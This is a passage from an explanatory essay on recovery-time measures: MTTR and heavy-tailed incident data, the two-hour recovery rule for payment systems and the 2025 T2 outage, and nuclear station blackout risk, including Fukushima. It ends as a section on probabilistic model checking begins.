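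Davidovič proposes better measurements for some purposes. The Chief I/O's *How to Analyze Incidents Better with the Right Metrics* quotes his advice that a team improving one step of its response should measure only that step. If a company buys a better alarm, it should measure detection time, because the hours engineers later spend on diagnosis and repair only add noise. Nash recommends service level objectives and other customer feedback, records of how many people and teams each incident involved, and the study of near misses.

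### Heavy tails

Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports. It held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations by March 2022 and has since grown to more than 10,000. The incident durations she plotted were far from a bell curve for every company, and she thinks this makes the mean meaningless.

The VOID is good evidence that the durations are skewed, but weaker evidence of how often very long outages occur. Companies choose which incidents to publish, and Nash warns that people must decide when an incident began and ended, sometimes with little information.

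Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, a blog post, makes the stronger claim that incident durations follow a power law, meaning that the probability of an incident lasting longer than t falls in proportion to t^(−α) for large t. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the formula above no longer applies. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, so there is no true MTTR to estimate.

The post illustrates the problem with simulated data. Every month has 25 incidents drawn from the same power-law distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes. In the first year, MTTR starts below 5 minutes, jumps to about 12, improves steadily for several months and then becomes much worse. A manager would think these changes meant something, although the underlying distribution stayed the same. The post also cites the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb's result that, for a power law in which a fifth of the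 cases account for four-fifths of the total, estimating the mean takes over a billion times as many observations as for a normal distribution.

The simulated distribution is extreme. Its α of about 1.04 is barely high enough for a finite mean, and around 62% of the incidents last exactly one minute. The post acknowledges that it offers no evidence that real incidents follow a power law. The case against MTTR doesn't depend on a power law, though, because the lognormal calculation above gives a milder version of the same problem.

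A recovery bound is less sensitive to extremely long outages. As in the military's distribution-free tests, an outage that exceeds a one-hour limit counts as one miss, whether it lasts two hours or two months.

Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) raises a more basic objection, drawing on the methods that factories use to distinguish routine variation from a real change in a process. It argues that an unstable process is unpredictable, so its past average doesn't describe it, and that an incident is by definition a case of a system going out of control. If so, past percentiles are no more reliable a guide than past averages.

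This objection goes too far for routine failures. A broken radar is also out of control in some sense, yet its repair times can be regular enough to test. If engineers undo bad software releases every week in much the same way, their records should help predict next week's repair times. The objection is much stronger for a failure like the one in November, when an unlucky combination of conditions triggered a hidden defect and the automatic response made matters worse.

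### What operators use in 2026

MTTR remains common. *What is MTTR?*, a page by the monitoring vendor Dynatrace, updated in June 2026, still calls it essential. Octopus Deploy, another software vendor, considers MTTR useful in the surveys of DORA, a research programme that compares software teams across the industry, but warns that it may mislead a single team. Survey respondents choose from broad ranges, from less than an hour to more than six months. Separating the two uses makes sense because differences that large, across many teams, can stand out from noise that would hide a 10% improvement in one team.

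One critique, *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, a talk by de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, argues that MTTR produces spurious insights and perverse incentives. For instance, a team could lower its average by recording more trivial incidents. De Vesine and Luck also accept that businesses will measure something, so engineers need to offer alternatives. *Incident response metrics*, a guide from the incident-management vendor Rootly, suggests publishing the median and the 90th percentile next to the mean as a compromise.

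GitLab's *Incident Metrics* keeps the abbreviation MTTR but defines it as the median time from the start of customer impact to its mitigation, over a rolling 30 days, with a target of under 30 minutes. Another target is to mitigate more than 80% of incidents of severity S1 and S2 within 30 minutes. This second target is nearly a recovery bound in form, since it specifies a kind of event, how time is measured, a time limit and a minimum share of incidents. It is still a target, and a month of data is weak evidence of whether a team can meet it. A team that has ten such incidents a month and a 90% chance of mitigating each in time will miss the target about one month in four. Mitigation also means only that the impact on customers has ended, which may be well before engineers have repaired the underlying fault.

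After the November outage, Microsoft set itself a goal of resolving worldwide incidents within an hour, according to internal memos described in Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). The memos also described slow deployment of fixes around the world and scattered diagnostic data. Responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while they struggled to maintain a shared understanding of the problem.

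Office Watch's *Microsoft Code Red* (2026) stresses that the overhaul is an internal priority and gives customers no guarantee. Even if Microsoft meets the goal, an hour-long outage for all of a customer's users would reduce that month's uptime to 99.86% and trigger a 25% credit under the December 2025 terms. It will be harder to prove that Microsoft can meet the goal, because failures on the scale of this outage, which the company called the most damaging to customers in Exchange Online's history, are too rare to provide a useful sample. Microsoft could rehearse parts of the recovery, but it could hardly shut down the entire service 59 times to test the full process.

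## The two-hour recovery rule for payment and settlement systems

Microsoft chose its own one-hour goal, but regulators set the recovery time objective (RTO) for operators of the world's main payment and settlement systems. Regulators expect these operators to be able to restart critical systems within two hours of a disruption and to finish the day's settlement by the end of that day. Their plans have to work even in "extreme but plausible" scenarios, such as a cyberattack that corrupts data at every site.

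The rule covers financial market infrastructures, the systems through which banks and traders settle what they owe one another. Payment systems move money between banks. Securities depositories record who owns which shares and bonds, and settlement systems exchange those securities for cash. Clearing houses stand between buyer and seller and complete the trade if one of them defaults.

### Why two hours and the same day

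Large payments in euros go through T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the national central banks. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, T2 settled an average of 431,067 payments a day in 2025, worth €1.9 trillion. In about eight days, it settles a value equal to the euro area's annual output. Banks often pay out money they expect to receive the same day, so when the system stops, each bank may be waiting for another's payment before it can make its own.

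The end of the day matters because banks that borrowed from the central bank during the day must repay by then, and because an unsettled payment leaves both sides unsure how much money they have. In Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), the finance professor Alistair Milne said that if a T2 outage had continued into a second day, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived.

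An operator that set its own RTO by comparing the cost of downtime with the cost of recovery would count its own losses but few of anyone else's, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the RTO instead. The two-hour recovery limit and the end-of-day settlement limit cover different cases. A system that fails at 10:00 and returns at noon has the afternoon to clear its queue, but one that fails at 17:00 can return within two hours and still end the day with payments unsettled.

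### From 2001 to the 2026 toolkit

The rule goes back to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which closed offices and cut telecommunications in Lower Manhattan. Some financial firms had backup sites so close to their main offices that they lost both. In 2003 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies responded with the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System*. They asked core clearing and settlement organisations to be able to resume work on the day of a disruption, and to aim to do so within two hours. They also asked them to choose backup sites that did not share power, telecommunications or staff with the main site.

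In 2012 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) made two-hour recovery a worldwide standard in their *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. National authorities then wrote it into their own rules. The Federal Reserve's version, which LegalFix's *§ 234.3* reproduces as it stood in 2019, requires a business continuity plan "designed to enable" critical systems to resume within two hours and settlement to finish the same day, "even in case of extreme circumstances".

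CPMI and IOSCO applied the same limits to cyberattacks in their 2016 guidance. They told operators to design and test their systems to resume safely within two hours, but to use judgement during a real disruption so that restarting does not increase the risk to themselves or others. They also told operators to plan for missing the two-hour target. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a voluntary collection of practical advice on governance, scenarios, recovery plans and testing, leaves this guidance unchanged.

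In each version, the promise is about what the operator's plan and systems can do, so the length of a single outage, whether one hour or eight, doesn't prove whether the operator complied. Compared with a recovery bound, the rule sets a two-hour limit, measured from the disruption, for a very broad class of events, but it includes no probability.

That class of events depends on what each operator considers plausible. The toolkit suggests starting from the operator's critical systems and the outside companies they rely on, then adding past incidents, intelligence about attackers and cases from other industries. The operator grades each scenario's effects, such as damage to data integrity and disruption to participants, on a fixed scale so that the scenario is neither arbitrary nor exaggerated. This is sensible, but an operator can't use it to work out how often something worse will happen.

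### What operators have to show

The most basic evidence is a second site. The Federal Reserve requires one far enough from the first to have a "distinct risk profile", so that one flood or power cut is unlikely to disable both. It also requires operators to test the whole plan at least once a year. In a failover test, the operator runs its work from the second site. At one such test a year, the 59 faultless tests needed for a 95% bound would take 59 years.

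A planned failover is also easier than an unplanned one because staff know what they are going to do and the first site is usually healthy. The Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, gets somewhat better evidence by rotating live operations between regions. After such a rotation in October 2025, faults in its new collateral system delayed updates to banks' credit lines in T2. The delays affected participants, but the rotation revealed problems that might otherwise have appeared during an emergency.

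Tabletop exercises test how managers decide whom to call, what to shut down and when to restart. The managers talk through an imaginary disruption while an organiser gives them new and sometimes contradictory information. No machine has to recover, so the exercise can include events too dangerous to stage. In a red-team test, by contrast, hired experts attack the operator's real systems.

The toolkit's suggested measures for boards and managers include mean times to detect, respond and recover, which have the weaknesses already described. They also include the percentage of restorations from backup that succeed, which is more useful for bounding recovery, provided the operator counts failed and abandoned attempts.

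Supervisors review the plans and the tests. From 2020 to 2022, CPMI and IOSCO assessed 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions as they stood in February 2021. Lambert (2022), in *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*, reported that a small number had not designed their cyber recovery plans to meet the two-hour limit, nearly nine years after the *Principles* were published. CPMI and IOSCO called this a serious concern. They also found plans that fell short under extreme attacks, too little testing after major system changes, too few comprehensive scenario tests, and tests that did not involve participants and suppliers enough.

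The assessors anonymised the results, so a bank could not learn from the report whether its clearing house was among the few. They reviewed plans and testing practices, so the findings don't show how many of the other infrastructures would have recovered in two hours.

### When the backup copies the damage

Operators set up the second site to protect against fires, floods and bombs. To lose as little data as possible, they copy each change to it almost at once, which can bring the recovery point objective (RPO) close to zero. But the Industry Working Group's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* (2021) explains that replication can also spread corruption to every backup that stays connected. The group included DTCC, Euroclear, LCH and two central banks, all of which run infrastructures of this kind.

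Suppose malware starts adding a digit to every transfer at 09:00 and staff notice at 11:00. The second site holds the same wrong transfers, so switching to it doesn't help. Staff must find a clean recovery point, the latest moment when they can trust both the data and the programs. It may be well before 09:00, because the attacker may have altered the software days earlier. They then restore from copies made before that point, remove the malware, and use the banks' own records to reconstruct the genuine payments made since. On average, T2 handles more than 50,000 payments in two hours.

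If the operator restarts the system before removing the malware, the system sends out more wrong payments. Settlement systems make payments final so that recipients can safely pass the money on, and money sent by mistake may have moved through several banks before anyone notices. Sending it back takes a new payment, which compensates for the error but doesn't reverse it. The Industry Working Group notes that some operators can't use certain correction methods because those methods would put finality in question.

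An operator can prepare by storing copies outside its own infrastructure, in a form that nobody can overwrite. This also protects against an attacker who deletes backups. An older copy is more likely to predate the attack but leaves more transactions to reconstruct, so the operator needs several copies of different ages and a quick way to check them. The group judged most of its recovery tools potentially feasible for extreme scenarios, but its members had not implemented many of them, for reasons that included differences in system design, complexity and the speed at which corruption spreads.

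The 2016 guidance also suggested a technically different backup system, which the same malware would be less likely to disable. The Industry Working Group rejected this as impractical because the operator would have to build and maintain two systems that process every transaction identically, each with its own vulnerabilities, and switch customers between them without their noticing.

CPMI-IOSCO now warn that attackers using AI can find a weakness and write an exploit in hours, while traditional security processes took days or weeks to detect and fix problems. An operator that restores a clean copy without fixing the original weakness may soon be attacked again.

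### The dispute over a fixed limit

The Industry Working Group accepts two hours as a target but argues that after an attack, an orderly and accurate recovery matters more. Finding the clean recovery point can take a long time. Some operators can resume with some data missing, while others can't restart until they have restored and reconciled everything. When a lot of data needs repair, the group expects two hours to be very difficult even after heavy investment. It considers same-day recovery and settlement a more realistic goal, even for a milder event that affects one data centre.

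Part of this argument follows from the group's definitions. It defines "extreme but plausible" scenarios as ones in which corruption has reached several or all data centres, or recovery takes until the end of the day or longer, so the second kind misses the two-hour target by definition. Corrupted data is still a real difficulty, and operators know better than regulators how long reconciliation takes, but they would also benefit from a looser rule.

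The regulators had addressed the point about accuracy in 2016, when they told operators to use judgement before restarting. They have not relaxed the two-hour target. In 2022 they treated the lack of a two-hour plan as a serious failing, and in 2026 they called the existing standards "highly relevant and fit for purpose". The toolkit does include sections on the conditions for safe resumption and on when to disconnect a compromised participant and let it reconnect.

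Both sides agree that an operator shouldn't restart on bad data, but they disagree about whether a limit is still worth having if operators may have to miss it. The two-hour limit gives operators a stronger reason to pay for clean copies of their data and fast checks than a same-day limit would. But a bank that depends on the system learns very little from the limit about how long a serious attack would stop its payments.

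### The T2 outage of February 27, 2025

The clearest public test of the rule was a storage failure, not an attack. It stopped T2 and T2S, the Eurosystem's platform for settling securities trades, on February 27, 2025. The start times below come from *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and most of the later times come from Reuters.

| Time (CET) | Event |
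|---|---|
| 08:07 | T2S starts to fail |
| 10:15 | T2 starts to fail |
| 11:30 | Crisis managers open an emergency channel for critical payments |
| Shortly before 16:00 | Staff begin moving to the backup |
| 17:15 | The move is complete |
| 18:00 | Settlement resumes |
| 24:00 | Both services close for the day |

T2 was down for about 7 hours and 45 minutes, nearly four times the limit, and T2S for almost ten hours. (The ECB's annual report gives ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, which appears to be the wrong way round.)

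The ECB found that a critical hardware component and the mechanism meant to take over from it had failed at the same time, which the vendor considered unprecedented. Staff first suspected the database that the two systems share. If the database had been corrupt, a failover would have carried the errors to the backup, so staff kept the systems offline and searched through transactions for the error. They didn't establish that the fault was in the hardware until the afternoon.

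So the problem of corrupted replicas delayed recovery from a fault that had corrupted nothing. A broken component calls for an immediate failover, while a corrupt database calls for waiting, and in the first hours staff could not tell which they had. Let q be the probability that the data is corrupt, W the cost of waiting for a diagnosis if it turns out to be sound, and L the extra cost of restarting on corrupt data. Waiting is the better choice if qL is greater than (1 − q)W, that is, if

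q > W / (W + L).

If restarting on corrupt data would do 20 times as much damage as waiting, then waiting is right whenever the probability of corruption is above about 5%. Holding back may well have been reasonable given what staff knew in the morning. The failure was the wrong diagnosis, which took most of the day to correct.

Almost three-quarters of T2's downtime passed before the failover began. Settlement resumed slightly over two hours after that. At that speed, staff would have narrowly missed the two-hour limit even if they had started the failover the moment T2 failed, with no time for a diagnosis. A failover test timed from the order to switch would not measure the delay before that order.

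The Eurosystem had worked on failover before. Central Banking's *Eurozone’s RTGS system suffers major outage* reported that T2's predecessor could not offer full service for around 11 hours in October 2020. After five major incidents that year, the ECB hired Deloitte to review them, and Finextra's *ECB draws up action plan to address IT outages* lists failover and recovery tests among the resulting workstreams. An ECB official told Reuters that the Eurosystem had completed this overhaul shortly before the 2025 outage.

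### Did settlement finish the same day?

It did formally, because the Eurosystem extended the day. T2 normally stops taking interbank payments at 18:00, the time it restarted that day. The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday* reported that the deadline for exchanging securities for cash moved from 16:00 to 22:00. Central bank officials told Reuters that work to clear most of the queue went on into the early morning. *Update on T2 operations* (Debeaumont, 2025), an ECB presentation, shows the number of unsettled payments peaking on the day of the outage.

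Some payments cleared too late for banks to process them on Friday. Welfare payments arrived late for more than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, and salaries and pensions arrived late for many people in Austria. A Dutch broker said that some clients had paid interest on borrowed money that never reached them. ESMA (2025) announced that national authorities did not expect securities depositories to charge the usual penalties for trades that failed to settle on February 27 and 28, but waiving the penalties did not get traders their securities.

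The emergency channel handled a few dozen payments, each of which a bank had to submit by hand. It could protect some of the most urgent payments, such as those in foreign currencies, but not the hundreds of thousands that T2 and T2S process on a normal day.

Despite the outage, T2 was available 99.8% of the time that year, above its target of 99.7%. The ECB measures availability on business days between 02:30 and 18:45, which comes to about 4,140 hours a year. The target therefore allows around 12 hours of downtime a year, six times what the two-hour rule permits for one outage.

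### What the central banks changed

The Eurosystem replaced the faulty component, the vendor issued updates and the operators improved their monitoring. The central banks' post-mortem listed 20 actions on monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication, and they had completed most of them by the end of 2025.

One action concerned the late closing, since banks can't always keep their own systems running as long as T2 does. In *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, presented in June 2026, the ECB's Chris Körner (2026) reported the results of a survey that drew 107 replies from participants. More than half could cope with a delay until at least 22:00, but in 2025 the services closed two hours later than that. Crisis managers now plan to work backwards from 22:00. If banks and central banks need X hours to finish the day's critical payments on the emergency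 system, managers must start preparing to use it at 22:00 minus X, whether or not engineers expect T2 to return soon. The ECB had not yet determined X. If it is more than four hours, managers in the same position as in 2025 would have to start before 18:00, when T2 came back.

The ECB has also moved towards testing with real payments. It scheduled a six-hour live trial of the emergency system for March 11, 2026, and required critical participants to take part (Körner, *Operational matters*, February 2026). Critical participants must also test their backup connections in live operation every six months, according to Körner's June presentation of the same name.

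T2 has failed several times since. On May 5, 2025, a hardware fault stopped it from 12:36 to 14:29, and a failover within the same region restored it seven minutes inside the two-hour limit. On November 24, 2025, a software release changed the format of a log and used so much processing capacity that T2 slowed severely for almost five hours. It is unclear whether the two-hour limit applied, because the system was slow but not down. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reported two more outages after a software update, on June 29 and July 6, 2026, the second of which lasted less than an hour. The quick recoveries are encouraging, but they followed different and apparently simpler faults, and there are too few of them to estimate the chance that T2 would return within two hours if staff again had reason to distrust the backup.

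## Restoring power to nuclear plants before the core is damaged

The deadline for restoring power at a nuclear plant depends on the heat its fuel produces, whereas regulators chose the two-hour limit for payment systems. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, still around 1% of full power several hours later, and most of the pumps that remove this heat run on alternating current from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators start. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout, and its operators must restore power before the remaining cooling fails. Core damage is unrecoverable, though restoring power afterward may still limit the release of radioactivity. Safety analysts therefore use the probability of restoring power in time to estimate how often a core will be damaged.

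### The station blackout rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made blackouts a formal safety issue in 1980. According to the NRC's *Item A-44*, there had been numerous reports of emergency diesel generators failing to start and run. In 1988 the NRC issued the station blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, which requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover from it. This time, called the coping time, is how long the plant can keep its core cooled without alternating current.

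Under the rule, each plant's coping time depends on how many emergency generators it has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose grid power, and how long the grid will probably take to return. The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power* doesn't specify a number of hours. The Electricity Forum's *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors* puts the coping time of many US reactors at only four to eight hours.

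During a blackout, the plant relies on pumps driven by steam or by their own diesel engines, and on batteries for control. Analysts usually assume that the pumps stop once the batteries are flat. The NRC's 2005 *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* lists battery lives from one hour at Oconee in South Carolina to eight at Wolf Creek in Kansas. The batteries at Monticello in Minnesota lasted four hours, or ten if operators connected alternative ones.

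Plants show that the core would survive a blackout mostly through engineering analysis of batteries, pumps and cooling water, because nobody cuts all power to a working reactor as a test. The rule requires a test where one is practical. A plant that relies on an additional power source must test how long that source takes to start and connect. If the test shows that the source can power the shutdown equipment within ten minutes, the plant needs no coping analysis.

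The rule sets no minimum probability that power will return within the coping time. For that, analysts turn to records of past grid losses.

### How long the grid stays out

Idaho National Laboratory analyses these records for the NRC. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) counts 189 cases from 1987 to 2023 in which a US reactor lost grid power to all its safety circuits and needed all its emergency generators. It sorts the cases by cause. Plant-centred losses start in the plant's own equipment, switchyard losses in the yard that connects the plant to the transmission lines, and grid losses in the wider network. Weather losses come from storms with broad effects.

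For each cause, they fit a lognormal distribution to the recovery times since 1997. Military testers used the same model for repair times. The result is a non-recovery curve, which gives the probability that grid power is still out after t hours.

| Cause | Events | Median | Mean | Out after 1 h | After 4 h | After 8 h | After 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 16 | 1.7 h | 18.6 h | 59.5% | 34.7% | 23.9% | 11.3% |
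| Switchyard | 32 | 1.4 h | 5.8 h | 57.6% | 26.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Grid | 17 | 1.4 h | 3.6 h | 60.1% | 22.3% | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| Weather | 20 | 6.2 h | 44.5 h | 82.1% | 58.7% | 44.9% | 24.8% |

Separating the causes matters most for long outages. After one hour, outages that began in the plant, switchyard or grid are almost equally likely to be unresolved, but after a day an outage caused by weather is 13 times as likely to be unresolved as one caused by the grid. A storm can bring down lines that crews must rebuild, while a grid failure may leave the equipment intact.

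The curves are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Johnson and Ma wanted to use only the most recent 15 years, but those recovery times did not fit a lognormal distribution, so they went back to 1997 to find a set that did. This gave them more events, but it also means they chose the data partly for its fit to the model. They warn that older data can make recovery look too quick, because recovery times have lengthened. Their trend line for all causes rises from about one hour in 1997 to more than six in 2023. The curves combine reactors in operation with reactors that were already shut down, but most of the evidence for the rise comes from the shut-down reactors, and Johnson and Ma found no significant trend for those in operation.

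Small samples add to the uncertainty. The mean recovery time for plant-centred losses was 4.5 hours in the 2018 edition, which used data from 1988 onwards, and is now 18.6 hours. The median rose much less, from 0.9 to 1.7 hours, so most of the change is in the tail of long recoveries, which are the ones that matter for a blackout.

### A worked calculation

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

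blackouts that outlast the deadline per year = f × g × r,

where f is the yearly frequency of losing grid power, g is the probability that the emergency generators then fail, and r is the probability that the grid is still out at the deadline.

From 2009 to 2023, operating US reactors lost grid power 32 times in 1,362 reactor-years, so f is 0.0235, or about once in 43 years. For g, Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimates that a plant's emergency power system has an average probability of 0.00179 of failing during a 24-hour emergency. For r, suppose that the deadline is four hours. The 32 losses comprised six plant-centred, nine switchyard, seven grid and ten weather events. Weighting the four-hour column of the table by these counts gives

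r = (6 × 0.347 + 9 × 0.265 + 7 × 0.223 + 10 × 0.587) / 32 = 0.372.

The product is 0.0235 × 0.00179 × 0.372, or 1.6 in 100,000 per reactor-year. That is one blackout lasting past the deadline in about 64,000 years of reactor operation, or one roughly every 700 years across the 93 reactors in Ma's study.

| Deadline | Probability that the grid is still out | One blackout beyond the deadline per |
|---|---|---|
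| 4 hours | 37% | 64,000 reactor-years |
| 8 hours | 25% | 95,000 reactor-years |
| 24 hours | 12% | 205,000 reactor-years |

Doubling the coping time from four hours to eight reduces the risk by only a third, because many weather-related power losses last longer than eight hours. Improving the generators can reduce it more, since halving g halves the risk for any coping time.

This estimate is deliberately crude. It assumes that the generators fail at the same moment as the grid, that nobody repairs them, and that there is a single deadline for restoring power. In the NRC's 2005 models, the deadline for a typical Westinghouse reactor ranges from one to seven hours, depending on whether the steam-driven pump works and how fast coolant leaks from valves and pump seals. The models also allow for repairs. If two generators fail, they put the chance that crews will have at least one running again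 within four hours at 52%.

The NRC summarises its results as a similar product. The average reactor loses grid power 0.0359 times a year, the generators then fail with probability 0.00151, and the plant's remaining defences fail with probability 0.0552. Multiplying these gives about three cases of core damage in a blackout per million reactor-years. The last factor covers pump failures and leaks as well as late recovery, and it implies that about 17 in 18 blackouts would end without core damage.

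The results here also depend on when recovery is counted as complete. Both studies use the time when staff could have reconnected grid power to a safety circuit, which analysts partly have to judge. Staff often reconnect it later than that, because they keep the generators running as a precaution. When the NRC used the actual reconnection times, its estimate of core damage rose from three in a million to seven in a million. The earlier time is reasonable, because operators in a real blackout would connect the grid as soon as they could, but more than half of the higher estimate depends on that judgement.

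The evidence for the generators comes mainly from tests. From 1998 to 2002, plants recorded almost 24,000 attempts to start a diesel generator, about 250 for every real loss of voltage. Based on these data, a generator has an estimated 2.2% chance of being unavailable or failing within eight hours. In 162 real emergencies from 1997 to 2003, generators had six failures that staff could not quickly correct, and the corresponding estimate is 3.5%. The difference is within statistical uncertainty, but the NRC considered it a potential problem. If every generator were twice as unreliable as estimated from the tests, the estimated frequency of core damage would nearly triple.

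### When several generators fail together

That threefold rise occurs because plants have spare generators. If each generator fails with probability p and failures are independent, two fail together with probability p² and three with probability p³, so doubling p multiplies those probabilities by four and eight. Generators can also fail together from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, a maintenance error repeated on each machine or a defect in a common design. The probability of this common-cause failure grows only in proportion to p, and it limits how much extra generators can help.

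According to the NRC's figures, a diesel generator has a 0.5% chance of failing to start, a 0.25% chance of failing in its first hour and a 0.08% chance of failing in each later hour. It is also out of service for maintenance 0.9% of the time. For a 24-hour emergency, these add up to roughly p = 3.5%.

The NRC estimates common-cause failures from plant records. In a pair of generators, 2.1% of failures to start and 2.8% of failures to run disable both. In a group of three, 0.47% and 0.74% disable all three, and in a group of four, 0.12% and 0.21% disable all four. Multiplying these shares by the failure probabilities gives the second column below.

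| Generators (one is enough) | All fail independently | All fail from one cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 0.018% | 0.022% |
| 4 | 0.00015% | 0.0050% | 0.0051% |

The totals leave out mixed cases, such as two generators failing from one cause and a third by coincidence. For two and three generators, they are still close to the NRC's approximations of 0.2% and 0.02%. If failures were independent, each additional generator would reduce the risk about 29-fold. When common causes are included, the third generator reduces it about ninefold and the fourth about fourfold.

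If generators failed independently, a plant with three of them and four hours to restore power would, by a simple estimate, have one blackout longer than four hours every 2.7 million reactor-years. Including failures with a common cause changes the estimate to one every 520,000 reactor-years or so. Almost all of this fivefold increase comes from a kind of failure that would be easy to overlook in a record of single breakdowns, because it accounts for less than 1% of individual generator failures.

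Neighbouring reactors can also lose power together. A storm or a network failure can cut power to a whole site, and the blackout of August 2003 did so at nine reactors on seven sites. Johnson and Ma count 43 losses of grid power from 2009 to 2023, 13 of which came from six incidents that each hit several reactors. They estimate that when one reactor on a shared site loses grid power, there is a 28% chance that all of them do. A plan to borrow a neighbouring reactor's generator may therefore fail because that reactor needs it too. For this reason, the NRC usually gives such arrangements only partial credit in its models, but it later acknowledged that the 1988 rule assumed only one reactor on a site would black out.

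### Fukushima Daiichi

The NRC's 2005 study left out accidents that begin with an earthquake, fire or flood at the plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a flood struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan within an hour of each other.

The earthquake at 14:46 cut every power line to the site. The three operating reactors shut down and the emergency generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Some air-cooled generators were undamaged, but most of these couldn't deliver power because their switchgear was under water. Only one generator, at unit 6, kept supplying power, and it saved units 5 and 6. Units 1 to 4 had no alternating current, and units 1 and 2 lost their batteries too.

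Under Japanese safety guidance, designers did not have to consider a long blackout, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired. In practice, regulators counted a blackout as short if it lasted 30 minutes or less. The plant's batteries could last around eight hours if they stayed dry. Grid power did not reach units 1 and 2 for about nine days, or units 3 and 4 for about eleven, and by then the cores of units 1, 2 and 3 had melted.

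The disaster that cut the power also made it harder to restore. Damaged and congested roads delayed the generator trucks, and crews then had trouble finding dry switchgear to connect them to. They worked in the dark among debris, and aftershocks and tsunami warnings repeatedly forced them to stop. On the afternoon of March 12, they had just laid a cable from a truck to unit 2 when hydrogen from the damaged core of unit 1 exploded and wrecked the cable. Radiation then made further work slower and more dangerous, so the late recovery at unit 1 also delayed recovery at unit 2.

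In the three-factor calculation, r should be the probability that power is still out given that both the grid and the generators have failed. But the non-recovery curves come from grid losses of all kinds, and in nearly all of them the generators worked, the site was accessible and the switchgear was dry. Using the curves for a blackout therefore assumes that whatever disabled the generators does not affect repairs to the grid, which is plausible for a faulty fuel pump but wrong for a tsunami.

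Even a rare exception can substantially raise the estimated risk. In the worked example, g × r is 0.00179 × 0.372, or about one in 1,500. If one grid loss in 1,500 came from a disaster that was certain to disable the generators and block repairs past the deadline, these disasters alone would double the estimated risk. Past grid losses could not rule this out. Even if all 189 US cases had been independent and none had been of this kind, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such disasters would be about one loss in 63. Analysts have to estimate their frequency from other evidence, such as geological traces of past floods and earthquakes.

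### Portable equipment and its critics

In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a loss of all alternating current and of normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. That month, its *Station Blackout* (2012) invited comments on amending the blackout rules. Its *Mitigation of Beyond Design Basis Events* (2019) turned the orders into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which also covers instruments that monitor spent fuel pools.

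Plants meet the requirement in three phases. They first rely on installed batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators kept in protected storage on site, and finally bring in heavier equipment from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver this equipment within 24 hours. The plan must keep the fuel cooled indefinitely, or until the plant can cool it without the plan, so it does not depend on a forecast of when the grid will return.

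This approach is a better response to Fukushima than a longer coping time would have been. Planners assume the plant has lost power, whatever the cause, and a flood at the plant is unlikely to reach a depot hundreds of miles away. But the local equipment still has to survive, and staff have to move and connect it on a damaged site before the batteries run out.

The main criticism is about how large a disaster the local equipment must survive. After Fukushima, the NRC had plants reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and some found worse hazards than their designers had assumed. The NRC's staff proposed that the new rule require protection against the reassessed hazards. In January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and left the NRC to deal with those hazards plant by plant. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that plants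 would have to prepare only for outdated hazards. The majority's approach avoids burdening plants where the new estimates make little difference, but Baran's objection is stronger on this point, because a flood too high for the equipment store to withstand may disable the grid, the generators and the portable replacements together.

The NRC is now revising the part of the federal code that contains both rules. A proposal of July 1, 2026, which Power Magazine describes as a package of 17 measures, would among other things give plants more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. If a plant justified such an alternative with a calculation like the one above, the result would depend on how its analysts had treated shared causes.

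## Checking a recovery bound in a mathematical model

An analyst can multiply the nuclear estimate's three factors by hand, but a system that can fail and recover in thousands of ways needs software. In probabilistic model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states with random moves between them and write each requirement as a logical formula. A program then calculates whether the model satisfies each requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, dates the logic used for continuous-time systems to the late 1990s. The program accounts for every path through the model, including rare ones that a test of 50 repairs would probably miss. However, the result applies only to the model, and the equipment may behave differently.

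### Reading the formula

The usual model for checking a recovery bound is a continuous-time Markov chain. The system is always in one of a finite number of states, and each possible move to another state has a rate. If a repair has a rate of r per hour and nothing else can happen, the probability that it finishes within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt), and the mean repair time is 1/r hours. The rate stays the same however long the repair has already taken, which is a strong assumption. Under the lognormal distribution that fits military repair times, a repair that has already taken a day will probably need more time to finish than one that has just begun.

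Engineers write requirements for such a chain in continuous stochastic logic. Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria (2017), in *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis*, give this example:

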